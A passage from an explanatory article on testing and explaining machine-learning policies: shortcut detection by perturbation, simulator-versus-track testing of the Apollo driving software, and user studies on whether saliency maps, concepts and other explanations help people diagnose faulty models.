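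The success rate can also rise after a repair while the policy still relies on a shortcut. *PerturBot* (2026) notes that a policy can succeed in familiar scenes whether it uses the shortcut or the right evidence. It proposes testing with two kinds of edit, one that alters the input but not the correct action, and one that changes the correct action by a known amount. For the cart, the engineer could add a shadow, then separately move the painted line by 0.5 m. A sound policy ignores the shadow and follows the line. The method's score combines both responses, so a policy that ignores all input scores zero.

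In the bookshelf task, changing the balance of the demonstrations CUPID had picked out raised the robot's success rate from 44% to 84%. This supports the diagnosis because the researchers had set up the link with the white background themselves. With an unknown fault, the engineer would also need to know whether a different change to the demonstrations would have worked just as well.

### From the simulator to the test track

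An explanation can pass all these tests in a simulator and still describe something that never happens on a real road. To compare the two settings, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed simulation of a test track in California and ran the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5 both in the simulation and in a real car.

In the test, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated partway. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. They called a run unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of the car's centre, which is about 0.4 m from its front bumper. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% were unsafe. The researchers chose seven runs to repeat on the track with a dummy.

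| Expected result | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Barely safe | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Barely safe | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Barely safe | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
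| Safe | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Overall, 5 of the 8 runs expected to be unsafe were unsafe, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 expected to be safe were safe. The simulator was useful for choosing tests but unreliable for predicting individual runs. For example, the "barely safe" case with the largest simulated distance produced a near miss at 1.94 m.

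Some of the disagreement arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand. To allow for this, the researchers simulated four track runs five times each, using the pedestrian's actual movements from those runs. Where they differed most, the real and simulated paths were 5 to 11 apart on a scale that combines metres and seconds. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by only 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't model the slight slope of the road accurately.

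The researchers replayed Apollo's records and attributed one unsafe run to perception, one to prediction and four to planning. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Planning was the likely cause in another run of the same test. In the typical planning failure, the software switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking. These attributions are hypotheses, because the researchers didn't replace the suspected component and run the test again. But they suggest that a failure can carry over to the real car and have a different cause there.

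An engineer also has to test the explanation on the track, by changing the suspected trigger and repeating the run. One safe run is weak evidence, because if a test is unsafe in 5 of 8 runs, a single run will be safe about 38% of the time with nothing changed, and three in a row will be safe about 5% of the time. More repetitions take a lot of labor, since eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

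### Do explanations help people find the fault?

A correct explanation must also lead people to the right conclusion. The generated images in Olson and colleagues' study helped people recognise a flawed game-playing policy, but the evidence for other kinds of explanation is less encouraging.

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to test a dog-breed classifier and rate whether they would recommend it for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People firmly rejected networks with wrong labels or lost weights, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. For the network that relied on the background, most people noticed that the map didn't highlight what they expected, but the median ratings were 2 or 3, and some people recommended the network anyway.

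The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues included 200 people and a comparison group who saw only the predictions. The researchers warned some participants about possible irrelevant cues. These are the median ratings on the same scale:

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
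| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered people's willingness to recommend the faulty network, but only to the middle of the scale. The training images lowered the rating of the sound network just as much, so they seem to have caused general doubt. Only people who had both the warning and the concepts rejected the faulty network. The explanations in this study did not make people overconfident, but they rarely led to a firm diagnosis.

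Overconfidence was a problem in a study of Ms. Pac-Man policies by Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained each policy to pursue one goal, which was to eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive, or lose a life as soon as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of the policies' behaviour and had to identify each policy's goal.

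| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the policy in a similar earlier situation | 53.0% |
| Rewards the policy expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Expected rewards helped mostly with the policy that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, so people seem to have misread the maps consistently.

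People were often much too confident, and their accuracy was unrelated to how well they thought they understood an explanation. More confident answers were more often right with the videos, but more often wrong with the descriptions of the next action. The study compared people's accuracy with guessing, not with the accuracy of people who had no explanation, so it can't show whether any of the explanations made people less accurate. People did best when they simply watched more of the policy's behaviour.

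People may judge their own conclusions better if they can test them. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a small study in which people tried to find what triggered a policy's behaviour. Eight used a tool called ASQ-IT to request clips that might confirm or refute their ideas, and six of them adjusted their confidence for good reasons. Another became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

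Five others watched clips that a program had chosen. Four of them also adjusted their confidence sensibly, but typically by losing confidence because the clips didn't help them check their ideas. Four of the five had already guessed the correct trigger from their first two videos, compared with two of the eight who used ASQ-IT.
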